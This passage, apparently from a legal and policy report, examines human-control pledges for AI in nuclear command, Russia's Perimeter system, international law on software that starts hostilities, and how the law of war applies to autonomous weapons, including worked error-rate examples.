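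Russia's delegate made a broader case, arguing that states should discuss AI in nuclear command as part of strategic stability, and primarily among nuclear-armed countries. He also called the initiative premature because governments do not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, and any commitment would be open to many interpretations. He did not argue that a machine should be allowed to decide to use nuclear weapons. Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves that decision to the president, but no Russian pledge specifically about AI's role in it is known.

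India abstained, but its delegate told the committee that humans would make decisions to use nuclear weapons. The delegate also said that the concepts needed more discussion, that AI could improve nuclear command systems, and that states should not stigmatize a whole technology. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for the delegation, repeated the principle of human control on October 19, 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

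According to RSIS, China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Its speech on a different resolution may help explain its caution. In that speech, China objected to uniform standards of nuclear transparency and argued that each country should disclose information voluntarily and according to its own circumstances. RSIS reports that Pakistan thought the resolution ignored risks from AI outside command systems and overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage those systems and what they disclose. We found no Pakistani pledge to keep the launch decision in human hands.

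Neither Israel nor North Korea explained its vote when it spoke on the nuclear resolutions, and no pledge from either was found. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces is a special concern because it provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not mention AI or a machine that launches by itself. It gives Kim Jong Un sole command, so "automatically" may refer to standing orders that officers would carry out. But if North Korea ever automated the response, this provision would be hard to reconcile with the Assembly's demand.

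### The treaty conferences of 2026

The NPT review conference in spring 2026 was an obvious place to follow up the resolution, since it brought together all five recognized nuclear-weapon states and most of their critics. It ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes, so it adopted no commitment on AI. It was the third review conference in a row to fail. An agreed final document would have been a political commitment, not a treaty amendment, but Russia would have had to accept its wording.

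At a conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend, and none of the treaty's parties has nuclear weapons.

The General Assembly also had the subject on its agenda in the fall of 2026. No new resolution or vote on it was found.

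### Perimeter

Russia's Perimeter system, which is about 40 years old and often called the "Dead Hand," would test these promises most severely. It is a backup for ordering retaliation after a nuclear strike has destroyed the leadership or cut its communications. Most public knowledge of it comes from Bruce Blair, who described it in 1993, and from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command. David Hoffman drew on Yarynich's account in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Russia has never published the design, so the following sequence is a reconstruction.

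1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on and, by doing so, gives conditional permission to retaliate.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on the country's territory, such as flashes, ground shocks and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
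5. The officers fire command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Blair wrote that those missiles could then leave their silos without any action by local crews.

People therefore act at the beginning and near the end. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version with no duty officers but, by Hoffman's account, rejected it. It is less clear what the remaining officers could do. They would be cut off from their superiors, with orders that already covered this situation and little means of checking the sensors. An officer might refuse to fire, as anyone in a launch crew might, but the system was not designed to rely on officers deciding anew whether to retaliate.

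Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and the leader died. That is safer than launching immediately on radar data, but it creates another risk. If a nuclear accident or a single unauthorized explosion coincided with a communications failure while the system was on, the officers might see the same indications as after an all-out attack.

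Perimeter entered service in 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that it was still on duty. Whether Russia has since added AI to it is not publicly known. The original design did not need AI, because a few fixed conditions were enough to trigger it.

### What each formula covers

The table compares the promises by the part of a nuclear launch that each one reaches.

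| Text | Information behind the decision | Decision to use | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-power statement, 2022 | Human control and involvement in critical actions | Assumes that governments decide | Human control and involvement in critical actions |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Human control and oversight | No autonomous initiation | Human control and oversight |
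| India's statements, 2025 and 2026 | Not covered | Humans decide | Not covered |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026, as Bessent described it | Unclear | Human involvement in major actions | Unclear |

The resolution has the broadest scope because it applies to whole command systems, which RSIS defines to include systems for situational awareness. Section 1638, a 2024 US provision, is the strongest on execution.

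Whether Perimeter complies with these promises depends on their wording. Russia could argue that the system satisfies the Lima formula, because a leader decides in advance to permit retaliation and officers fire the command rockets. The three-power formula would be harder to meet, because sensors supply the information that activates the officers' authority and, if Blair was right, the last step at the silos needs no crew. The fully automatic version that Soviet planners rejected would violate the resolution outright, but it might be defensible under the Lima formula if switching it on counts as the decision.

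### Obstacles to a binding text

Russia's and India's objection about the lack of definitions is stronger against a treaty than against a declaration. Two presidents can endorse "human control" without agreeing on what it means, but treaty negotiators would have to settle whether an officer with two minutes to read a program's conclusion has control. However, the resolution proposed talks to develop common understandings, so the lack of definitions was a weak reason to vote against it.

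Secrecy is probably the larger obstacle to a binding rule. Governments hide the workings of nuclear command partly because an enemy who understood them could try to disable or deceive the system. Under a binding rule, other parties would ask for proof of compliance, and a state could not easily prove what its software does without exposing that system. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons face a similar verification problem, though each state has less at stake in any single weapon.

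Nuclear powers also worry about the legal effect their votes might later have. In their statement rejecting Mexico's text, the United States, Britain and France denied that the nuclear ban treaty contributes in any way to customary international law. RSIS interprets the votes against resolution 80/23 as an attempt to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations. The concern has a legal basis, because repeated resolutions can be evidence of what states believe the law requires. But the three governments weakened any claim to be persistent objectors by restating the principle of human control when they explained their vote.

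The Trump administration has a more general objection to international rules on AI. During the debate on a separate resolution about military AI, the US delegation warned against "creating a global governance regime," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5. According to the United Nations record, Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained, so their difficulty with Mexico's text seems to be specific to nuclear weapons.

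A binding agreement limited to the decision to launch would avoid some of these problems. It could use the Lima wording, which the United States and China have already accepted and which matches India's position, and it would require little disclosure about warning systems. Russia would still have to agree, and might want an assurance that Perimeter was lawful. The agreement would prohibit machines from deciding to launch, which no government openly proposes to allow, but states could still automate the warnings that humans would rely on to decide.

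## Whether software may start hostilities

No rule of international or US law expressly forbids a state from letting software fire the first shot of a conflict. Under the law on resort to force, the shot's legality depends on whether it was justified. The state is responsible for the shot whether a person or a program fired it. But deciding whether force is justified requires judging another government's intentions and the alternatives to fighting, which is much harder to automate than recognizing a missile.

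### The tests for lawful force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The defending state must report to the Council immediately. Customary law also requires defensive force to be necessary and proportionate.

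In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that only force that is serious in its scale and effects counts as an armed attack, which gives a state the right to use force in self-defense. A few shots across a border may not qualify. The United States disagrees and claims a right of self-defense against any unlawful use of force. Software that decided whether to fire back would have to judge how serious an incident was and who caused it. Its programmers would first have to choose between the two legal positions, because a response that is lawful under the US position could be unlawful under the Court's.

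Many states and scholars also accept self-defense against an attack that is imminent but has not begun, although others dispute this. In the classic wording, which US secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote in 1841 about the British destruction of the American steamer *Caroline*, the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." Software may be fast enough to respond in such a case, but somebody still has to know that an attack is coming. Deeks, Lubell and Murray pointed out in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2018) that governments sometimes move troops as a bluff, and that there have been relatively few recognized armed attacks since 1945 from which a program could learn.

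*Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence* (Kleczkowska, 2023) finds no legal ground for excluding autonomous weapons from self-defense altogether. But it concludes that states should not use them in anticipatory self-defense, because that concept is vague and the weapons are unpredictable.

Force is necessary only if no peaceful alternative is reasonably available. According to Roscini (2026), *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, a state need not have tried negotiations or sanctions if it could reasonably expect them to fail. Necessity is rarely in doubt while an attack is under way. Before or after an attack, it depends on matters such as whether a warning would work or whether the Security Council has acted effectively, and a missile battery has no information about such matters. Roscini argues that a person must therefore be able to interrupt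 an automated response if the Council steps in.

On the majority view, proportionality limits the response to what is needed to stop the attack. The ICJ applied this test in *Oil Platforms* (2003). After a mine laid by an unidentified party badly damaged one American warship without killing anyone, US forces destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. The Court assessed the operation as a whole and found it disproportionate. A program that checked each strike separately could therefore approve every strike in a campaign that was disproportionate overall.

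Scholars disagree about whether programmers could ever encode these tests. Deeks and colleagues thought proportionality was harder to calculate than the civilian damage estimates militaries already make, but similar in kind, so a solution might be only a matter of time. Roscini doubts that "reasonable" and "excessive" can be written as code. His objection is stronger against fixed decision rules than against current language models, which can generate detailed arguments about whether a response was reasonable. Testing such a model would still be difficult, because governments disagree about the right answer in many past cases.

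### An aircraft at the border

Suppose countries A and B are close to war. A has set an air defense battery on the border to fire without human approval. A military transport from B, with a broken transponder, flies toward the border but stays on its own side. The software classifies it as an attacking bomber, and the battery shoots it down, killing the ten people on board. An hour later, B bombs the battery.

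Nobody was attacking State A, so on a literal reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter it had no right of self-defense. Its shot was an unlawful use of force unless the law requires intent or excuses the error.

Most writers hold that a state breaches Article 2(4) of the UN Charter only if it uses force intentionally, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, shows that intention can mean several things. Suppose state A sets a missile battery to shoot at state B's aircraft, and the battery misidentifies a transport as a bomber and fires at it. If A must have intended to hit that particular target, the error means there is no breach. The more common view is that A need only have intended to use force against B, which probably covers the transport but would not cover a stray plane from country C. The broadest view covers C's plane too, but not a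 missile that launches because of a technical fault.

Buchan rejects the requirement of intention and would hold A responsible without proof of fault. Buchan does require causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without A's conduct and that A could reasonably have expected force to result when it launched the operation. A battery that fires automatically during a crisis seems to meet both conditions. This approach suits automated weapons because nobody has to find an intention in the software, but it also means that a state would violate the Charter's central rule through some genuine accidents.

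An honest and reasonable mistake might still excuse A. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts that excuse for on-the-spot defensive reactions. But in *Oil Platforms* the ICJ called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective," which suggests that such a mistake would not be an excuse.

Software complicates the excuse because the battery held no belief. A court would have to look instead at the people who chose the training data, tested the system and switched it on. Unlike a frightened officer, they may have known how often the system makes mistakes. If tests showed that it would take one harmless aircraft in a thousand for an attacker, and A deployed it beside a busy air route, A accepted that an error would eventually happen. A could not then easily plead force majeure, a defense based on events beyond a state's control, because that defense is unavailable to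 a state that assumed the risk.

B's raid has to pass the same tests. Katie Johnston, writing in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), argues that the definition of an armed attack does not require fault or intention, so a machine's mistaken strike could be one. The ICJ seemed less sure in *Oil Platforms*, where it remarked on the lack of evidence that Iran had aimed its mines at American ships. Even if Johnston is right, B must show that bombing the battery was necessary. If A had already admitted the error and switched the battery off, the attack was over and the raid looks like a reprisal, which the Charter forbids. If the battery was still tracking B's aircraft and A's officers were not answering calls, B has a much stronger claim. A probably used force unlawfully, though by mistake, while the legality of B's response depends on what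 B could reasonably have known an hour later.

### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The crew identified the Airbus as an F-14 fighter, received no answer to radio warnings, and reported that it was descending toward them. The ship fired two missiles about seven minutes after the plane took off.

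The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Navy investigators concluded that the equipment had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread the data. A program that relied on the recorded altitude might not have fired, so the disaster is not a simple argument for leaving such decisions to people. It does suggest that giving a person the decision is of little use unless that person has time to check the data.

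The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defense. Several other governments, including Britain, France and Japan, seemed to accept that such a mistake might not be unlawful. Iran sued at the ICJ, but the two countries settled in 1996 before any judgment. The United States paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

An older case supports stricter responsibility. In 1904, Russian warships fired on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea after mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. According to RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021), an international commission found the shooting unjustified even though it did not find the Russian commander negligent. But the case predates the UN Charter by four decades, and one inquiry is weak evidence of a general rule.

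### Software that advises on war

Deeks and colleagues expected governments to use machine learning mainly to inform decisions about war, and considered a computer making the final decision science fiction for the time being. They worried mainly that humans might end up making these decisions in name only. A small bias in one program's threat assessment could feed into a second program that recommends targets, and then into a third that predicts the enemy's response. The official making the final decision would see only the options these programs had not filtered out. People also tend to defer to automated advice, and an official who overrules a warning of attack risks being catastrophically wrong.

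They proposed that a warning program should show its evidence, such as satellite images of troop movements, and not just report a 90% chance of attack. A government has to justify its use of force to allies and the Security Council, and few would accept the explanation that "We went to war because the computer told us to." The government also could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the algorithm was unpredictable. In their view, a state is responsible for its software as it is for its officials, and has to test the software beforehand and oversee it in use.

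Among later writers, Roscini sees more possible benefits, since a program might estimate whether an attack will recur or whether measures short of force would be enough. Johnston argues that AI changes little, because the legality of resorting to force does not depend on how or why a state decided to fight. Her account of the law is persuasive, but a leader who relies on a bad forecast is still more likely to order force that turns out to be illegal.

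### Who may order force in the United States

Under the US Constitution, Congress declares war and the President commands the armed forces. Presidents have long claimed the power to repel sudden attacks. Modern administrations also claim that a President can order limited operations without Congress's approval if they serve important national interests and fall short of "war" in their expected nature, scope and duration. Congress has usually passed a law authorizing larger conflicts, and *Delegating War Powers* (2024) points out that every major US war in the last 60 years relied on a statute that gave the President the power to start it.

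The wording of a statute authorizing force can limit automation. The authorization passed after the September 11, 2001 attacks allows force against the nations, organizations or persons that the President "determines" were involved. A program that added a group to the list of covered groups by itself would not satisfy this text, although an official with delegated authority might approve its suggestion.

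The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending US forces into hostilities. The President must end the operation after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves it. But the law refers only to introducing "United States Armed Forces," does not mention machines and does not define "hostilities." In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air operations in Libya no longer counted as hostilities, partly because American personnel faced little danger. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its strikes on suspected drug boats, which it carried out largely with drones. By that reasoning, the military could use autonomous weapons in combat for months without triggering the 60-day limit.

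Most decisions to fire first would never go to the President. The Pentagon's standing rules of engagement give unit commanders the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Commanders need no permission from above to do so, and under these rules an "imminent" threat is not necessarily immediate. A commander who switches on an automatic defense is using this delegated authority.

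None of these rules expressly forbids delegating the decision to software. A federal statute lets the President delegate statutory powers to department heads and other Senate-confirmed officials. Software cannot be such a delegate, but an official could receive the power and treat the software as a tool. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* predicts that the speed of future wars will push presidents toward delegating decisions to AI, and finds that Congress and even the President may not know of every delegation already in force. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, whose work UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor* (2024) presents, urges states to check such systems against their domestic rules on delegation before building them. The Shenzhen understanding on major military actions adds only a political promise of human involvement.

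### Responses decided in advance

A pre-delegated response is an order for a unit or machine to take a certain action if a certain event occurs, without asking again. Leaders who give such an order judge necessity and proportionality before they know the facts of the incident. Kleczkowska accepts this in principle and says legality depends mostly on how people programmed the weapon and when they activated it. However, necessity and proportionality apply for as long as the fighting lasts, so an order that was lawful when given may become unlawful if the other side has since stopped fighting.

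The scope of a response matters more than whether it is automatic. Shooting down an incoming missile usually harms nobody in the other country and requires little legal judgment. Firing at the launcher requires knowing who launched the missile and whether more will follow. Striking a distant headquarters involves deciding how to fight a war.

Deeks and colleagues would set the limit near the bottom of that range. They concede that people may be too slow to stop a cyberattack, and would let a program respond with the lowest effect needed to halt it until a human can evaluate the situation. They would also have the program raise an alarm, and would leave any wider counterattack to political and military leaders. No treaty contains this rule, but it limits the program to the part of self-defense where the legal questions are easiest.

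### When two automated systems meet

Suppose that states A and B both patrol the border with armed drones. A's drone points its targeting radar at B's to identify it. B's drone is set to jam any targeting radar, and A's drone is set to treat jamming as the start of an attack, so it fires. B's ground battery then destroys the station that controls A's drone. Each rule might look reasonable to the engineers who wrote it, but together the rules could start a war in under a minute, and each government would sincerely claim that the other had attacked first. Neither could easily call the result unforeseeable, since both knew that the other had such systems.

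ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) examines four "complications", the first of which is the displacement of human judgment and the unintended escalation that may follow. An outsider could also cause escalation on purpose. Deeks and colleagues describe an attacker that takes over computers in a third country and uses them to strike a state with automatic defenses. The attacker might route the strike through the third country's critical infrastructure, so that the automatic reply does serious damage there and provokes a real war between the two countries.

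Some analysts compare the danger of software starting hostilities to the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and helped drive US share prices down about 9% before a rapid recovery. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in a key contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. The exchange could impose that pause on every trader at once. Nobody can do that to two hostile militaries, so each would have to build a pause into its own weapons and trust that the other had done the same. After the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran's leaders had time to consider their response. They took the case to the Security Council, and about two weeks after the shootdown they accepted a ceasefire in their war with Iraq.

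## How the law of war applies to an attack by an autonomous weapon

Most of the law-of-war rules that govern an attack by an autonomous weapon appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The core rules on choosing targets, limiting civilian harm and taking precautions still bind those six states because those rules are also customary law.

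These rules impose duties on people, not machines, as both the Red Cross and the US government agree. Software cannot judge whether civilian harm would be excessive, but the rules don't require a weapon to do so. The user of an autonomous weapon must make that judgment before activating it, without knowing the specific target.

### When the attack begins

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offense or defense. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, anywhere in its area and for as long as it stays active.

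The United States is less strict. It argued in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) that firing a weapon may be only one part of an attack, and that merely activating one may not be an attack at all. This argument fits a ship's gun that a crew leaves in automatic mode for a week in case a missile comes. It fits a radar-hunting munition less well, because nobody makes further decisions after the launch. On either view, a person has to apply the rules no later than the last human act.

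| Rule | What a person must know | When it matters | Can a person settle it before activation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal weapons review | How the weapon behaves in its expected uses | Before adoption, and again after significant changes | Yes, if the weapon still behaves as it did in tests |
| Distinction | Whether whatever the weapon strikes will be a lawful target | At the strike | Largely for tanks and radars, rarely for trucks or people |
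| Proportionality | Expected civilian harm and military advantage | When deciding on the attack | Only if limits keep the worst possible strike acceptable |
| Precautions | Which feasible steps would reduce civilian harm | From planning to the strike | Partly |
| Duty to cancel | Whether the facts have changed | Until impact | No |
| Surrender and wounds | Whether a person is out of the fight | At the strike | No |

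### Legal weapons review

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, as with chemical weapons and blinding lasers, and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. They also check whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody could direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, so a weapon can pass even if somebody could misuse it. Reviewers may attach conditions, such as a ban on use near towns.

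The legal review of an autonomous weapon depends heavily on test data. A lawyer can tell a good deal about an artillery shell from its design, but only testing shows how often a program mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and in what light or weather. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement at the Geneva talks, the US delegation said that reviewers should use realistic tests to understand a weapon's likely effects in different settings.

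Sweden and the United States set up standing procedures for reviewing weapons in 1974, before Additional Protocol I existed. Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland also conduct reviews. Article 36 binds all parties to the Protocol, but most have never disclosed a procedure. The United States is not a party, and states disagree about whether customary law requires reviews, so it conducts them under its own policy. No international body checks the results, which governments rarely publish. The US delegation proposed in *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020) that states share good practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Australia has held expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons, and its paper on them is in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

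Reviewers approve the version of a weapon that engineers tested. If the maker then retrains a drone's software on pictures of the enemy's newest vehicles, the drone may recognize those vehicles better but also start to mistake farm machinery for them. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again whenever a change affects how it selects or engages targets. The US delegation likewise favored reviews of modified weapons, and of uses that differ significantly from those already considered. Neither says how large a change must be to require a new review. If a maker updates its software every few weeks, a full review of each version could leave soldiers using an older and less accurate one. A workable compromise would be to approve a range of changes in advance, run the same tests on every version, and start a full review when the results fall outside the approved range.

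Testing before use would not work for software that keeps learning after activation, because nobody has tested the version that attacks. The ICRC concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. It takes a similar view of swarms whose collective behavior people can predict only as probabilities, and of systems whose output a user cannot understand, predict or explain. The customary rule does not clearly go that far. Artillery officers also predict where shells will land as probabilities, and testers can measure how reliably a program recognizes tanks without being able to explain how it does so. The ICRC's argument is stronger for conditions the testers never tried, because without an explanation nobody can tell whether the measured error rate will hold there. When the ICRC first proposed a ban on unpredictable weapons, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American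 Security told Defense One (2021) to expect debate over what "unpredictable" means, and that question is still open.

### The 10-day target for counter-drone weapons

On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo intended to get counter-drone weapons to American forces faster. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should complete reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information, and equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not need extensive review. The 10 days is a target rather than a fixed limit, because the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says "generally within 10 days." It also says the memo does not change the rules on operational use or authorize violations of law.

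Ten days may be enough to review a radio jammer, or an interceptor that another service has already reviewed, since the memo directs Pentagon components to share completed reviews. It is a short time to review a gun that picks its own targets near a busy airport. But the ten days begin only when reviewers have the necessary information, so a careful lawyer can still insist on seeing test results first.

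The rest of the memo makes it harder to refuse or delay approval. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must treat delay as an operational risk. A denied request to use a counter-drone system needs a signed explanation, and if an approval authority has not responded within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. The memo does direct commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

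A corrected version of the memo, dated November 5, now sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of its counter-drone task force. In *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reported no change to the 10-day target. The memo mainly concerns bases and other sites inside the United States, where domestic law, not the law of war, would govern most shots fired in peacetime.

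### Distinction and the rule on doubt

A commander may direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars generally contribute by their nature. A bus or a bridge may contribute because of its use, its location or the enemy's plans for it, and may stop contributing an hour later.

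The type of target largely determines what a person can decide before activating an autonomous weapon. The ICRC compares a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one triggered by the kind of utility truck that soldiers have taken over. Civilians may be fleeing in identical trucks. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature.

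Targeting people is harder still. The ICRC points out that a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. A human guard might not know the thief's motive either, but could challenge the thief or look for other evidence.

Under the Protocol, an attacker in doubt must treat a person as a civilian and a normally civilian object, such as a school, as protected. The Pentagon long denied in its law of war manual that customary international law included such a presumption. Since revising the manual in July 2023, it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

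Software represents doubt about a target as a confidence score, and somebody has to choose how high the score must be before the weapon fires. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in *A Reply to the Critics* (2013) that engineers could in principle build in these thresholds and that commanders could adjust them to the situation. The ICRC objects that these judgments depend on context and that nobody can reduce them to a formula. The objection is persuasive for people, whose status depends on intent and conduct, but less so for tanks, where the main question is whether the object is a tank.

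### How a small error rate produces many wrong targets

Suppose a group of loitering munitions searches an area that contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are enemy tanks and 980 are civilian. In tests, the software recognized 95% of tanks, a figure called its sensitivity, and mistook 2% of other vehicles for tanks, its false-positive rate. If it performs equally well in the field, it will flag:

- 20 × 0.95 = 19 tanks
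- 980 × 0.02 = 19.6, or about 20, civilian vehicles.

About half of its targets are therefore civilian vehicles. The software classifies 98% of civilian vehicles correctly, but they outnumber tanks 49 to 1, so the 2% it misclassifies produce about as many false targets as real ones. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time, and then two together.

| Conditions | Civilian vehicles present | Tanks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of targets that are wrong |
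|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 980 | 19 | 19.6 | 51% |
| Smaller area around the tanks | 80 | 19 | 1.6 | 8% |
| Longer search, during which four times as many civilian vehicles pass through | 3,920 | 19 | 78.4 | 80% |
| Stricter target profile (80% sensitivity, 0.1% false positives) | 980 | 16 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Smaller area and stricter profile | 80 | 16 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

The stricter profile spares about 19 civilian vehicles but misses three more tanks. The type of target can matter even more. If the enemy's 20 vehicles were ordinary pickup trucks and 300 civilians in the area drove the same model, software that recognized 95% of such trucks would flag 19 military trucks and 285 civilian ones. Capping the number of strikes would limit the total damage but not the share of errors, so munitions limited to four strikes in the original search would still hit about two civilian vehicles.

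Real errors tend to cluster, because software that misidentifies a tractor as a target once will probably do so again, and an enemy will try to cause errors with decoys. A false-positive rate measured on a test range therefore understates the rate to expect on a battlefield.

The original search would be unlawful on any mainstream view. The ICRC considers activating a weapon an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. A weapon that is wrong half the time would also fail the US test of whether it is reliable enough for its user to direct force at military objectives.

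The US approach and the ICRC's might disagree on the last row of the table. The US approach would probably allow the operation, which as a whole has roughly a one-in-twelve chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle by mistake. The ICRC's requirement that every possible strike be lawful would be hard to meet if read literally, although elsewhere the ICRC asks only that users predict a weapon's effects with a reasonable degree of certainty. The treaty limits the ICRC proposes would rule out the operation in any case, because civilians are present.

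The law of war sets no maximum error rate, and the example suggests why one would be hard to write. With the same 2% false-positive rate, 8% of the targets are wrong in one search and 80% are wrong in another, so a limit on that rate would be a poor guide to the danger to civilians. A limit on the share of wrong targets would count a mistaken strike on an empty truck the same as one on a full bus.

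The acceptable risk also depends on the alternatives. According to the United States, whether a person may rely on a machine's assessment depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether other information supports the assessment, and how urgent the decision is. A ship's crew with a few seconds to stop a missile may rely on an assessment that an artillery officer with an hour to spare should check. The disadvantage of this flexible standard is that two governments can reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. A state may still set a numerical limit for its own forces in a weapons review or its rules of engagement.

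### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker should expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must judge this in advance, on the information reasonably available. With an autonomous weapon, both the expected harm and the military advantage can change after activation. A tank may drive from an empty field into a street of apartment buildings, or its crew may abandon it, leaving little advantage in destroying it.

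A group of strikes can seem proportionate on average even when one of them is illegal. Suppose a commander expects 20 strikes on tanks, 19 in open country and one beside a crowded bus station, where it would kill 40 civilians. The average of two civilian deaths per tank might seem acceptable, but the strike at the bus station could well be disproportionate. The ICRC would assess each strike separately unless the strikes belong to one limited operation with a common aim, such as using several munitions to destroy an air defense network. The United States describes the commander as weighing the overall risk of activating the weapon against the expected advantage, which makes averaging across strikes easier to justify. Under either approach, the commander can avoid the problem by excluding the bus station from the search area.

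Schmitt thought proportionality was a difficult technical problem but not a hopeless one. Militaries already use software to estimate civilian harm, and people could set conservative limits beforehand on how much harm would be acceptable for each type of target. The military value of a target is harder to fix in advance because it depends on how the battle develops. Limits chosen in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon, so they would need an expiry time.

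### Precautions and the duty to cancel

People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible, given the humanitarian and military considerations. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the US delegation accepted that this duty applies to weapons that select their own targets. In the tank example, a commander could shrink the search area, launch when the roads are empty, or first send a camera drone to count the civilian vehicles.

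The duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon. If a commander could have used a remotely piloted drone, with a person checking each target, the ICRC thinks the law may require that choice. The United States uses the same rule to argue for autonomous weapons in some cases. If an autonomous weapon that attacks enemy forces entering an area is more selective than a marked minefield or an artillery barrage, the older ways of blocking them, using it may be a precaution that the commander should take. Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on the weapons available. If the enemy is jamming radio links, for example, the piloted drone may not be an option.

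Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Nobody can do this in advance, so a person has to monitor the weapon and be able to stop it, or engineers have to build in conditions under which it stops itself.

Existing law doesn't clearly require every weapon to have a recall function. Gunners cannot call back a shell, and states use fire-and-forget missiles without much legal controversy. But a shell is usually in the air for a minute or so, while a Harpy can circle for hours, long enough for a ceasefire to begin or a refugee convoy to arrive. The ICRC wants designers to let users monitor and deactivate an autonomous weapon, or else to fit an effective self-destruct or neutralization mechanism. It adds that such a mechanism alone does not satisfy the duty to take precautions. If a force has both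 a munition that its operators can stop after launch and one that they cannot, the rule on precautions may already require it to use the first.

### People who surrender or are wounded

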